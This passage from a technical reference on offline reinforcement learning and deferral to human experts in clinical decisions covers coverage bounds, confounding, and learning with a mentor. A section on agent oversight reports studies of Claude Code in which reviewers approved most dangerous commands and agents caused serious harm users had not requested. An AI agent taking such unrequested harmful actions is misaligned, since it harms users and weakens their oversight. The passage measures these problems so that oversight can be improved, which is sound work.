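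This result is compatible with Li and colleagues' much milder formula because $C^\star$ can itself grow exponentially with the number of steps. Xiao and colleagues also prove an upper bound for random logs with nearly the same exponent. Their proof uses the fact that, under random choices, the ratio at step $t$ (counting from zero) can't exceed $A^{\min(t+1,\,S)}$. If the process has few states, patients keep returning to the same ones and the exponent stops growing. Riverswim has two actions and 20 steps but only six states, so the factor in the lower bound is $2^5 = 32$ instead of about a million. Good results on a task this small are therefore weak evidence about hospital stays with a thousand states.

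Starting from a good policy doesn't help in the worst case either. Xiao and colleagues prove that the exponential requirement remains even if the hospital knows that its current practice is within $2\varepsilon$ of the best policy and wants to halve that gap. The current practice already achieves most of the attainable value, but its log may contain no information about how to gain the rest.

The requirement is much lower if researchers can place the process in any state and try any action, as they can with some simulators. The number of trials then grows only in proportion to $S \times A$, apart from the dependence on accuracy and the number of steps. Hospitals cannot do this with patients, but few diseases behave like a combination lock. Many sequences of doses lead to similar conditions, which keeps $C^\star$ well below its maximum. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible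 clinic, but a particular clinic may still learn a good policy from a log of ordinary size.

### Experiments with better and worse logs

The two kinds of quality are hard to separate in experiments. Sonabend-W and colleagues varied the noise in their Riverswim logs but always started from a well-trained expert, so $C^\star$ stayed low. Laroche and colleagues varied the baseline itself and found that SPIBB's caution helped with a good baseline but not with a poor one. This fits the theory, since a nearly optimal policy tends to produce a narrower log than a nearly random one. But the quality of the baseline's decisions and their variety changed together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

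Rashidinejad and colleagues cite earlier experiments that found a similar pattern. Methods that keep the new policy close to the behaviour policy did better on nearly expert logs, while methods that first learn a model of the process did better on randomly collected ones.

Xiao and colleagues object to the benchmarks. They report that promising results almost always come from logs of a noisy, nearly optimal policy, though they base this on their own examination of the benchmarks and give no count. They consider such logs unrealistic and think that using them steers researchers towards methods that exploit them, including pessimistic methods.

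Li and colleagues tested their pessimistic program on a gambling problem in which a player with up to 50 dollars bets on a coin that lands heads 45% of the time. They used logs of 54 to 22,026 samples, spread evenly across all states, bets and time steps. The shortfall from the best policy halved with every fourfold increase in data, almost exactly as the theory predicts. The program also did better than ordinary planning at every log size, most clearly on small logs. However, the constant in its penalty was 0.05, while the theorem's sufficient value is 16. As with SPIBB's thresholds, the setting that worked in the experiment was far less cautious than the one covered by the proof.

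### Settling for a policy that the log covers

If the log doesn't cover the best policy, a program may still be able to match a weaker policy that the log does cover. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that their single-decision bound holds for any target treatment if that treatment's coefficient replaces $C^\star$. Zanette, Wainwright and Brunskill (2021) prove a similar result in *Provable Benefits of Actor-Critic Methods for Offline Reinforcement Learning* for sequences of decisions in which action values are linear in a set of known features. Their bound applies to any comparison policy and depends on how well the log covers that policy. A matching lower bound shows that the result is nearly the best possible.

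In the ten-decision example, suppose the standard is wrong at two steps. The coefficient is 140,000 if the target is the best policy, but about 620 if the target is a policy that corrects only one of the mistakes. The guarantee applies to both targets at once, so the clinic doesn't have to decide which mistake to correct and automatically gets the more useful of the two bounds.

*On Sample-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* extends this approach to more general value functions. It replaces the ratio of visits with a measure of *data diversity*, which relates a value function's errors along the target policy to its errors on the logged decisions. A treatment with few records may then still be well covered, if the program can estimate its value from similar treatments. With $K$ patients, the main term of the bound on the loss against a target policy $\pi$ is proportional to

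$$\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)}{K}},$$

where $C(\pi)$ is the diversity coefficient and is smaller for more diverse logs. The paper proves the same bound for three families of methods. One searches for the lowest value consistent with the data, another adds a penalty during optimisation, and the third samples from a posterior. For the second family, the best earlier result shrank only with the cube root of $K$, so halving the loss took eight times as many patients instead of four.

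The posterior-sampling result is the closest of these to ESRL, and it holds in the worst case instead of on average over a prior. Unlike the ESRL theorem, it contains a coverage term. Like Zanette and colleagues' theorem, it also allows the behaviour policy to change in response to earlier results. This matters for hospital records because clinicians change their practice when they see how patients respond.

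A deployer's attitude to harm can also affect how well the log covers the target. In *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025) repeatedly learn from the same log with different penalties on cost to train policies that must keep their expected total cost below a limit. They argue that the error should shrink at the same rate for every penalty, perhaps with a different constant, partly because the concentrability ratio doesn't contain the reward.

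That is true for a fixed target policy, but changing the penalty can change which policy is best. Suppose the standard treatment is best when the clinic puts a high weight on side effects, and a rarely used treatment is best when the weight is low. With the log described earlier, the coefficient is 1.1 in the first case and 250 in the second. Because the error grows with the square root of the coefficient, the "constant" is about 15 times larger in the second case, and reaching the same accuracy takes more than 200 times as many records. A clinic that lowers the weight on side effects may therefore no longer have enough data to identify the best policy.

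## Handing a decision to a human expert

When a log contains too little evidence to choose between treatments, a clinic can have its policy defer, meaning it hands that decision to a person. In this section, the expert is someone who can examine the patient, except where a study used a stand-in.

### When to ask

For a patient with recorded state $x$, let $\ell_\pi(x)$ be the policy's expected loss, $\ell_E(x)$ the expert's, and $c(x)$ the cost of asking, all in the same units. Let $r(x)$ be 1 if the gate defers and 0 if it doesn't. The average loss is then

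$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_\pi(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[r(x)\,\big(\ell_\pi(x) - \ell_E(x) - c(x)\big)\big].$$

The gate affects only the second term, and each state contributes to it separately. The loss is therefore lowest if the gate defers wherever the inner bracket is positive, that is, wherever

$$\ell_\pi(x) > \ell_E(x) + c(x).$$

The rule goes back to Chow's work in 1970 on programs that can decline to answer. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes the original version, in which declining carries a constant penalty $c$. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, the program should answer only when it is at least $1-c$ confident. A threshold on the program's own confidence is enough here because nothing else varies between patients.

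With a human expert, $\ell_E(x)$ varies too. Suppose a policy and a clinician diagnose three groups of patients, and the policy's confidence on each group equals its accuracy on that group.

*Illustration constructed for this reference; the figures come from no study.*

| Group | Share of patients | Policy wrong | Clinician wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 70% | 5% | 12% |
| Second illness present | 15% | 30% | 10% |
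| Ambiguous tests | 15% | 40% | 50% |

The clinician is wrong for 17.4% of patients and the policy for 14%, so the clinic would choose the policy if it had to use one for everybody. But the clinician is much better than the policy with patients who have a second illness. The next table compares several gates, counting each question to the clinician as 0.05 errors.

| Gate | Wrong diagnoses | Wrong diagnoses plus cost of asking |
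|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 14.0% | 14.0% |
| Always ask | 17.4% | 22.4% |
| Ask if confidence is below 65% | 15.5% | 16.25% |
| Ask if confidence is below 75% | 12.5% | 14.0% |
| Deferral rule | 11.0% | 11.75% |

The policy is least confident about patients with ambiguous tests, so a confidence threshold sends them to the clinician first, although the clinician diagnoses them even less accurately than the policy does. Any threshold that also catches the second illness sends both groups, and the burden of the extra questions cancels the benefit. If the clinician has time for only 15% of patients, the threshold fills all of that time with ambiguous tests and makes the clinic's diagnoses worse than the policy's alone.

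### Learning the expert's strengths

A clinic could train one model to estimate the policy's accuracy and another to estimate the clinician's, then use the decision of whichever has the higher estimate. Mozannar and Sontag show that this works if both models can represent any pattern, but can fail if they are simpler. In their example, an expert classifies the larger of two groups perfectly, and the program can only separate cases with a straight line. If the program is trained on everyone, its line is fitted to both groups at once and probably suits neither. If it learned to predict and defer at the same time, it could leave the larger group to the expert and fit its line to the smaller one.

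Their method, an example of *learning to defer*, adds "defer" as one more output of the network, next to the possible answers. For a training case with correct answer $y$ and expert's answer $m$, the program minimises

$$-\log p_y(x) - \mathbf{1}\{m=y\}\,\log p_{\text{defer}}(x),$$

where the $p$'s are the network's outputs and add up to 1. The correct answer always earns credit, while deferring earns credit only in cases where the expert was right. If $q$ is the probability that the expert is right and $\eta_y$ the probability of answer $y$, the best outputs are $\eta_y/(1+q)$ for each answer and $q/(1+q)$ for deferring. Suppose the likeliest diagnosis has a probability of 70% and the clinician is right 90% of the time. The outputs are then about 0.37 and 0.47, so the program defers. In general, it defers when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the best available answer, which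 is the deferral rule with no cost of asking.

A deployer can add a penalty for asking the expert. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) gives the general form as a weight α on the expert's mistakes plus a fixed penalty β for each question. This α is not a significance level. The table above used α = 1 and β = 0.05.

The method needs cases for which the clinic knows both the correct answer and the expert's answer. Research cited in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) deals with missing expert answers, workload limits, several experts and conditions that change over time. A more basic problem is that a treatment log contains no correct answers. It records how patients did on the treatment they received, but not how they would have done on another.

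### When one decision leads to the next

In a sequence of decisions, the value of asking an expert today depends on what may happen tomorrow. Suppose the policy and the clinician choose different drugs that work equally well today, but the policy's drug leads to a crisis tomorrow in 40% of patients and the clinician's in 10%. A crisis carries a penalty of 5, and asking the clinician carries a penalty of 0.5. A gate based only on today's result would not refer the decision to the clinician, although doing so would reduce the expected crisis penalty by 1.5.

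If the clinic can also call the clinician tomorrow, doing so would reduce the harm of a crisis to 1. Each crisis then brings a total loss of 1.5, including 0.5 for the question, and asking today prevents a loss of only 0.45. That is less than the 0.5 lost by asking, so the gate should wait. The right decision today therefore depends on how the gate will behave later.

Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, deal with this by comparing deferral now with deferral one step later. Their method, Sequential Learning-to-Defer (SLTD), starts from a fixed policy that a hospital has received from elsewhere and may not be allowed to change. The hospital has its own log of what its clinicians did. As in ESRL, the program draws many models from a posterior distribution and works backwards from the last step. In each model,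 it calculates the value of letting the policy decide now, $V_\pi$, and of letting the expert decide now, $V_E$. Both calculations assume the same mixture of policy and expert decisions afterwards. The gate defers if

$$\Pr\big(V_\pi(s) < V_E(s) - c \,\big|\, \text{log}\big) > \tau.$$

With $c = 0$, the threshold $\tau$ works much like ESRL's significance level. A higher $c$ means fewer questions for the expert, and Joshi and colleagues suggest setting it lower in intensive care than in treating chronic illness. SLTD's gate, unlike ESRL's, operates while the policy is in use and requires the expert again each time it defers.

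SLTD also fits a separate model for each time step, in case the disease or the patient changes. This leaves fewer records for each model. In the sepsis log, each combination of state and treatment would average about half a record per step.

### Results for sequential deferral

Joshi and colleagues tested SLTD on three kinds of data. The first was a small artificial process with eight states and 15 steps. One state gives a reward of −5 and all the others give +1, and the policy chooses badly in three states that can lead to the harmful one. Partway through, the effects of the two actions swap, then later swap back.

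The second was a type 1 diabetes simulator with ten adolescent patients, followed for 24 hours, and 25 dose combinations. Each patient's physiology gradually changed into that of another patient. The third was a set of records from 32,960 people with HIV, covering 14 years on average and 25 drug combinations. Deferring meant changing to the second-line therapy in medical guidelines in one HIV case study, and using a therapy that clinical collaborators chose for a different subtype of the virus in the other.

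The table gives average values, where higher is better. The one-step variant defers to the expert based on the immediate reward. Percentages are the share of decisions handed to the expert.

| Data | Policy alone | Expert alone | SLTD | One-step variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial process | −1.8 | 5.5 | 8.0 (51%) | 5.6 (100%) |
| Diabetes simulator | 13.2 | 34.2 | 36.9 (40%) | 36.8 (41%) |
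| HIV, first case | 5.8 | 14.1 | 14.8 (34%) | 9.7 (53%) |
| HIV, second case | 3.3 | 5.6 | 8.8 (46%) | 4.6 (34%) |

SLTD had a higher average than either the policy or the expert alone in all four settings, while deferring to the expert about half the time or less. Its lead over the expert in the first HIV case was within the margin of error. Looking ahead made a large difference in both HIV cases and in the artificial process, where danger builds up before any reward is lost. It made almost no difference in diabetes, where a dose soon affects blood sugar.

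Mozannar and Sontag's method, which treats each decision separately, did badly on some of these tasks. It scored 3.8 in the first HIV case, less than the policy alone, and −15.2 in the diabetes simulator, where it deferred only 1% of the time. Part of the gap may arise because the method learns its own treatment recommendations instead of using the given policy.

Drawing many models also helped in the HIV data. Using a single model instead lowered SLTD's score in the first case from 14.8 to 9.3. In the two simulations, where the log left little uncertainty about the process, the number of models hardly mattered.

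Joshi and colleagues also suggest telling the clinician why the gate deferred. In one sample episode from each simulation, uncertainty about the model made up only about 1% of the total variance in the outcome at the first deferral. More records would hardly have reduced the uncertainty about the outcome there, so the clinician would have had to look for a treatment that lowers the risk itself.

However, no clinician made a decision in any of these experiments. The "expert" was a written rule or, in the diabetes simulator, another computed policy with some random choices. The HIV values are also estimates from records, and the reported results use the best settings that Joshi and colleagues found for each method. The experiments show that a gate can combine two policies well when the behavior of each is known, but they do not test how well it would predict a person's behavior.

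### What the physician knows and the chart doesn't

SLTD models the expert's choice as depending on the recorded state. But a physician at the bedside may also notice that a patient looks confused, or learn something from the family, and treat accordingly. An unrecorded factor that affects both treatment and recovery is called a *hidden confounder*. When there is one, a program that learns from the chart can produce badly wrong estimates of how well its own policy will work.

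*Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning* (Gao and Yin, 2023) gives a small example, retold here with gains instead of losses. All patients have the same chart, but half of them have a sign that the chart doesn't record. Patients with the sign gain 2 if they take a drug and nothing if they don't. The others gain nothing with the drug and 1 without it. Clinicians see the sign and make the better choice for 80% of patients in each group, so their patients gain 1.2 on average.

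In the log, 80% of the patients who took the drug had the sign, so their average gain is 1.6. A program given only the chart would estimate that giving the drug to everyone beats the clinicians by 0.4. The actual average gain would be 1.0, because half of all patients would get no benefit.

The physicians also look worse in the log than they are. They gave the drug to half of a group of patients with identical charts, which a program could easily misclassify as random choice. In the model of clinicians behind ESRL, departures from the standard are random in this sense. If the program copied the clinicians by giving the drug to a random half of patients, the average gain would fall from 1.2 to 0.75.

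A stricter significance level gives no protection here. As the log grows, the estimated gains settle at 1.6 with the drug and 0.8 without it. The posterior probability that the drug is no better goes to zero, so ESRL's gate opens at every positive threshold. The log also has excellent coverage, since each treatment makes up half the records, but variation in treatment helps a program only if the program can account for why treatment varied.

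### A second threshold

Gao and Yin limit how much the hidden information can matter with a sensitivity parameter Γ, which is at least 1. The odds of a treatment are the probability of receiving it divided by the probability of not receiving it. Their assumption is

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \le \frac{\text{odds of the treatment, given everything the clinician knows}}{\text{odds of the treatment, given the chart}} \le \Gamma.$$

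At Γ = 1, clinicians have no relevant private knowledge. In the example, the chart gives odds of 1 to 1, and the sign raises them to 4 to 1 or lowers them to 1 to 4, so the true Γ is 4.

The program uses importance sampling to estimate what would happen if everyone took the drug. It doesn't know the true treatment probabilities, but Γ limits each patient's weight to a range. In the example, the range is from $1+1/\Gamma$ to $1+\Gamma$, or from 1.25 to 5 at Γ = 4. The program chooses the weights that make its policy look worst. It gives the low weight to the 80% of treated patients who gained 2 and the high weight to the 20% who gained nothing:

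$$\frac{0.8 \times 1.25 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 5 \times 0}{0.8 \times 1.25 + 0.2 \times 5} = 1.0.$$

The clinicians' result needs no such correction, because the log directly records how their patients did. Since 1.0 is less than 1.2, the program leaves the decision to them.

The next table shows results for other settings and adds a clinic with the same patients, where clinicians choose at random. Patients there gain 0.75 on average, so giving everyone the drug would be an improvement.

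*Illustration constructed for this reference, extending Gao and Yin's example.*

| Γ | Worst case for the drug if clinicians use the sign | Choice | Worst case for the drug if clinicians choose at random | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | drug for all (wrong) | 1.00 | drug for all (right) |
| 2 | 1.33 | drug for all (wrong) | 0.67 | clinicians (wrong) |
| 4 | 1.00 | clinicians (right) | 0.40 | clinicians (wrong) |

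The program replaces more knowledgeable clinicians if Γ is too low and keeps clinicians it could improve on if Γ is too high. A moderate value is not a safe compromise, because a setting of 2 leads to the wrong choice in both clinics.

The clinic can't determine Γ from the log alone. The records of the clinic whose clinicians use the sign would look the same if those clinicians had chosen at random and the drug helped 80% of all patients. Gao and Yin propose using medical knowledge or an estimate from data, but any such estimate needs an assumption that the log can't confirm. A deployer therefore has to set Γ as well as a cost of asking. Ordinary calibration on held-out records from the same clinicians doesn't solve the problem, because those records are missing the same information.

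### What the bound guarantees

Gao and Yin train the treatment policy and the gate together to achieve the best worst-case result. Sending every patient to the clinicians is the same as current practice, so if that option is available, training never has to produce a combination that looks worse. Gao and Yin prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true change in loss compared with human practice is at most the worst-case estimate plus an error that shrinks with the square root of the number of patients. If the estimated improvement exceeds this error, the combination of clinicians and program is better on average than the clinicians alone.

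This guarantee compares the new arrangement with what clinicians did, including their use of signs missing from the chart. It requires Γ to be large enough and every treatment to have some minimum probability above zero, even for patients whose clinicians saw a reason against it.

The minimum probability has a large effect on the error. Gao and Yin give explicit constants for the related guarantee against a fixed baseline. Suppose outcomes range from −1 to 1, there are two treatments, each with a minimum probability of 10%, asking the expert costs nothing, and $\delta$ is 0.05. Reducing the error term to 0.1 then takes about 420 million patients, before accounting for the complexity of the policy. As with SPIBB, the case for using the method on a log of ordinary size has to come from experiments.

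Their experiments support the idea but rely heavily on simulation. One used patient data from the International Stroke Trial, but a model predicted the outcome of each treatment, and the three physicians were simulated. One physician had a Γ of about 2.7 and the other two had about 1.1. The method did best when the program used the correct values of Γ. With values that were too high, it still improved on the baseline of giving no treatment, but by less. A robust program that never deferred also improved on the baseline, but often did much worse than the version that could defer to the physicians. In an artificial task with much stronger hidden information, values that were far too low produced no improvement.

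In the artificial task, the hidden information was which treatment would work better. A real physician's private impressions may be less useful, or may reflect prejudice. Gao and Yin's method can account for this because it evaluates clinicians by their patients' outcomes. It also allows a separate Γ for each physician, and can send patients to the one who does best with similar cases.

Kallus and Zhou's *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (2018) uses the same kind of bound without consulting people. If no learned policy looks better than a fixed baseline in the worst case, the program returns the baseline. This protects patients from aggressive treatment based on misleading records, but it can't use the sign at the bedside. In the ideal case, where the true probabilities are known, Gao and Yin's rule is again to compare expected losses, including the cost of asking. A person who uses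 private information well may therefore be worth consulting even if the program has found the best possible policy based on the chart.

### How well do clinicians judge recommendations?

Many hospitals would instead show a physician the program's recommendation and leave the final decision to them. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested this arrangement with 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and a nurse played by a researcher.

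Each physician saw six patients with sepsis. For each patient, they prescribed fluid and a vasopressor, then saw a recommendation and could revise the doses. They also said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. The researchers had written all 228 recommendations themselves and made 76 of them unsafe by using extreme doses.

Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (95% confidence interval 75% to 91%). Including cases in which the physician asked for a senior opinion raises the figure to 92%, assuming the senior would have stopped the treatment. This is good evidence that trained people can catch gross errors. When the nurse tried up to three times to talk physicians out of their decision about an unsafe recommendation, only two of the 38 physicians, both junior, switched from stopping it to accepting it.

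But the physicians also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. If a program gave 10,000 recommendations and 1% were unsafe, physicians stopping them at the study's rates would stop 83 of the 100 unsafe ones and about 2,870 of the 9,900 safe ones. Stopping the safe ones would deprive many patients of a benefit if those recommendations are better than usual care, but would mainly take up physicians' time if they are only acceptable alternatives. We can't tell from the study which is the case, because nobody knows the best doses for sepsis, and physicians' own initial prescriptions varied widely.

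Festor and colleagues' experiment may overstate how well physicians would catch unsafe recommendations on a real ward. The physicians in the experiment had no time pressure, a third of the recommendations were unsafe, and the researchers had told them that nobody had yet tested the system on new patients. Subtler errors would also be harder to spot than extreme doses.

A common proposal is to help the physician by explaining each recommendation. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports eye-tracking data from 19 physicians in the same simulated ward. Physicians fixed their gaze on the program's screen an average of 962 times when its advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. They did not look appreciably more at the explanations in unsafe cases, although the sample was too small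 to rule out a difference. How useful physicians said the explanations were did not correlate with how much they looked at them.

### Over-reliance and repeated approval

Nagendran and colleagues define *automation bias* as the tendency to ignore contrary information, or not to look for it, after accepting a program's answer as correct. Software agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer, are a demanding test because they can ask for permission dozens of times in one session. Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs software. Its users approve 97% of its requests to carry out individual actions, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

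If 99% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. They refused the command in only 143 sessions, or 13.6%. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

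An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. It stopped 800 that the testers approved, while the testers stopped six that it let through. Anthropic sells the product and used these results to justify making the classifier the default, so an independent replication would be valuable. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in this experiment, and the 89% alone doesn't show whether it can tell harmful commands from harmless ones. The testers were also working in an artificial environment, with no project of their own to protect.

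Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with the classifier. This comparison has the same weakness as a treatment log, because users chose their own mode and those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work.

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans for whole tasks, compared with 3% of single actions. They may find plans easier to judge or have stronger opinions about them, so the difference doesn't prove that they are more alert to danger when they review plans. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to systems in active use. Claude Code also returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

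Users supervise agents differently as they gain experience. An earlier Anthropic analysis of millions of interactions, summarised in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, found that new users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes this as a move from checking every action to stepping in when something looks wrong. The agent paused to ask questions more often than people interrupted it. More interruptions suggest that users keep paying attention, but the figures don't show whether they intervened at the right moments.

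The intensive care physicians caught 83% of unsafe advice, while the software testers caught 13.6%. The two groups differed in training, the kind of error and what was at stake, so no single cause explains the gap. One plausible contributor is that each physician made six decisions and had to choose a dose before seeing the program's, while the testers answered a long series of requests that were nearly all harmless.

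If frequent questions make reviewers less careful, the expert's loss in the deferral rule depends on the gate's threshold. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. If the gate asks about every action and reviewers catch 5% of the dangerous ones, as testers did late in a session, they would catch 0.5 on average. If it asks about only 20 actions, including nine of the dangerous ones, and reviewers catch 17% of those, as testers did early in a session, they would catch about 1.5. Lowering the threshold to send more decisions to people may therefore reduce protection, and the deployer would need to measure the reviewers' error rate again.

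## Asking for help while still learning

A program that learns by acting must usually take an action to find out what it does, and some actions can't be undone. Suppose the program knows that one treatment leaves patients chronically ill and has never tried a second, which kills in world A and cures in world B. The program observes the same things in both worlds until it tries the second treatment, so the probability $p$ that it ever does is the same in both. It therefore kills a patient in world A with probability $p$ and misses the cure in world B with probability $1-p$. At least one of these probabilities is 50% or more, whatever rule the program follows.

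*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Most theorems about learning avoid it by assuming that the program can recover from any error. PSRL, for example, restarts with every episode, so if one patient dies, it goes on to the next. Other theorems assume the program has some knowledge in advance, such as a policy known to be safe. A third option is to let the program query a *mentor*, a person or trusted policy that shows what it would do. A mentor who knows that the second treatment kills won't prescribe it, so the program can learn to avoid it without a death.

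### Planning against the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an idealised program of this kind. It has a prior over a set of world models, which predict observations and rewards from the whole history so far, and another over possible mentor policies. It updates both as it learns. At each step, it does the following:

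1. It ranks the world models by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total probability exceeds a setting $\beta$.
2. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case value across these models. This value is $Y$.
3. It draws one world model and one mentor policy from the posteriors and calculates $X$, the value of following that mentor in that world.
4. It draws a positive random number $Z$. If $X > Y + Z$, or if $Y = 0$, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the program follows its own policy.

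Suppose three models have probabilities of 60%, 36% and 4%. A new drug has a value of 0.9 in the first, 0.8 in the second and 0 in the third, while the usual treatment has a value of 0.7 in all of them. At $\beta = 0.95$, the program keeps the first two models and prefers the new drug. At 0.97, it also keeps the third, so it prefers the usual treatment. In that case, if the sampled mentor would achieve 0.9 and $Z$ is spread evenly between 0 and 2, the program has a 10% chance of handing over to the mentor. If every policy had a value of 0 in the third model, the program would be certain to hand over.

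Raising $\beta$ can only add models, which can only lower $Y$. For a given history, a query is therefore at least as likely with a higher $\beta$ as with a lower one.

### What the pessimism setting guarantees

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world and the mentor's true policy each have a prior probability above zero, and that the true rewards stay above some positive minimum. They prove that for every $\beta$ between 0 and 1, with probability 1, the value of the program's pessimistic policy is at least the mentor's in the limit and the probability of a query goes to zero.

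Neither result bounds how long this takes. Cohen and Hutter note that traps make regret bounds impossible in general environments. The comparison with the mentor also starts from whatever situation the program has reached. If the program has already caused an irreparable disaster, the mentor could do no better from there, so the program still meets the guarantee.

A third result covers the disaster itself, and this one depends on $\beta$. Let $E$ be an event that has never happened, such as a fatal overdose. The probability that the program ever causes $E$ for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

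$$\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}.$$

Here $w(\mu_E)$ is the prior probability of a "twin" of the real world that is identical to it until $E$ happens and gives no reward afterwards. The set of models includes this twin only if $E$ is simple enough to compute.

The proof relies on the twin and the real world making the same predictions until $E$ happens, so no evidence before then can make the twin less probable relative to the real world. If $\beta$ is high enough to keep the twin among the chosen models, any action that causes $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The program then picks something else or hands over to the mentor.

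Designers don't need to describe the event in advance, which helps when they can't list every way to fail. But they must know how high to set $\beta$, and that depends on a prior probability that is hard to assess. If $w(\mu_E)$ is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% takes a $\beta$ of at least 0.99999999. At 0.95, the formula gives an upper bound of 50,000, which doesn't limit the risk because a probability can't exceed 1.

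Letting the mentor choose every action for a while can help by making the real world more probable, but it can't raise the twin's probability relative to the real world's. If the twin is one 10,000th as probable as the real world, a 1% limit still requires a $\beta$ of at least 0.999999.

$\beta$ also doesn't determine how closely the program copies the mentor. In an example from Cohen and Hutter, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 1/2. At every $\beta$, the program eventually chooses the better action more than half the time. As $\beta$ approaches 1, the program becomes unlikely ever to take an action that the mentor would never take, but it can still take the mentor's actions in different proportions than the mentor does. The method is a mathematical ideal, practical only for very simple sets of models.

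### Asking when a case is unfamiliar

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses the distance between cases instead of Bayesian calculations. In each of $T$ rounds, the program sees a case $x$ and either acts or queries a mentor, who follows a fixed policy $\pi^m$. The payoff $\mu_t(x,a)$, which the program never observes, is the probability that action $a$ avoids catastrophe in that round. Regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe in all $T$ rounds, minus the program's. As $T$ grows, both the regret and the share of rounds with a query should go to zero.

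To transfer an answer from one case to another, the program relies on an assumption called *local generalization*:

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

If the program uses the mentor's answer for case $x'$ in case $x$, the risk changes by at most $L$ times the distance between the two cases. For instance, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray and an otherwise similar 3.1 mm spot probably call for the same response. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, the numbers that describe the two spots must be far apart.

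Even with this assumption and a perfect mentor, if a program's share of queries goes to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1. The proof divides the possible cases into many small sections, each with its own correct action. Suppose there are 10,000 equally common sections and a wrong action has, on average, a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing catastrophe. If the program makes 1,000 queries in a million rounds, it has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. It will make about 450,000 wrong choices, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000. One query per section would be enough in this example, but for any program whose queries become rare as $T$ grows, the cases can be divided finely enough that it still fails.

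The positive result therefore also requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class of limited complexity, such as the class of rules that give a drug when a reading exceeds some cut-off. For these rules, the cases must not be too concentrated on particular readings, since an adversary who chose every reading exactly could keep exploiting the remaining uncertainty about the cut-off.

The program gives each candidate policy a weight. It queries the mentor at random from time to time and lowers the weight of any policy that disagrees with the mentor. Before taking an action, it also compares the current case with the stored cases in which the mentor chose that action, and queries the mentor if the current case is too far from all of them. The weights limit how often the program departs from the mentor, and the distance rule limits the harm each departure can do.

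If $n$ numbers describe a case, the regret is at most of order $T^{-1/(2n+1)}\log T$ and the number of queries at most of order $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. Both bounds hold for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization.

### When one mistake changes everything after it

The 2025 paper extends this to sequences in which an action can affect all later states and nobody resets the program. It measures regret by comparing the program's total reward with what the mentor would get from the same starting point, so falling into a trap that the mentor would have avoided counts against the program in every later round. Both regret and the number of queries are at most of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, so regret per round and the share of rounds with a query go to zero as $T$ grows.

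The two problems are linked because a departure from the mentor can lose at most the rewards of all $T$ rounds. If the total extra risk of ending up in different states shrinks as $T$ grows, then $T$ times that risk grows more slowly than $T$.

In this method, the deployer sets $\varepsilon$, the distance beyond which a case counts as unfamiliar. For every $\varepsilon$, Plaut and colleagues bound the total extra risk by $L\varepsilon R$, where $R$ is a bound on the number of disagreements with the mentor. Halving $\varepsilon$ halves this bound, but the bound on queries about unfamiliar cases grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^n$, where $n$ is the number of features. With ten features, halving $\varepsilon$ makes the bound on these queries 1,024 times as large.

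The next table applies the rates to a million rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms. The last row uses the 46 features from the sepsis experiment.

| Features ($n$) | Share of queries, 2024 rate | Share of queries, 2025 rate | Rounds until the 2025 rate falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 25% | 10% | 1 million |
| 10 | 72% | 53% | $10^{22}$ |
| 46 | 93% | 86% | $10^{94}$ |

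With dozens of features, the guarantee therefore allows the program to query the mentor in nearly every round for any realistic period. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting from a log could considerably reduce the number of queries, because they would no longer need to cover the whole space, but leave that to future work. Their program also ignores rewards and learns only from the mentor, so unlike Cohen and Hutter's, it cannot discover that another action would earn a higher reward.

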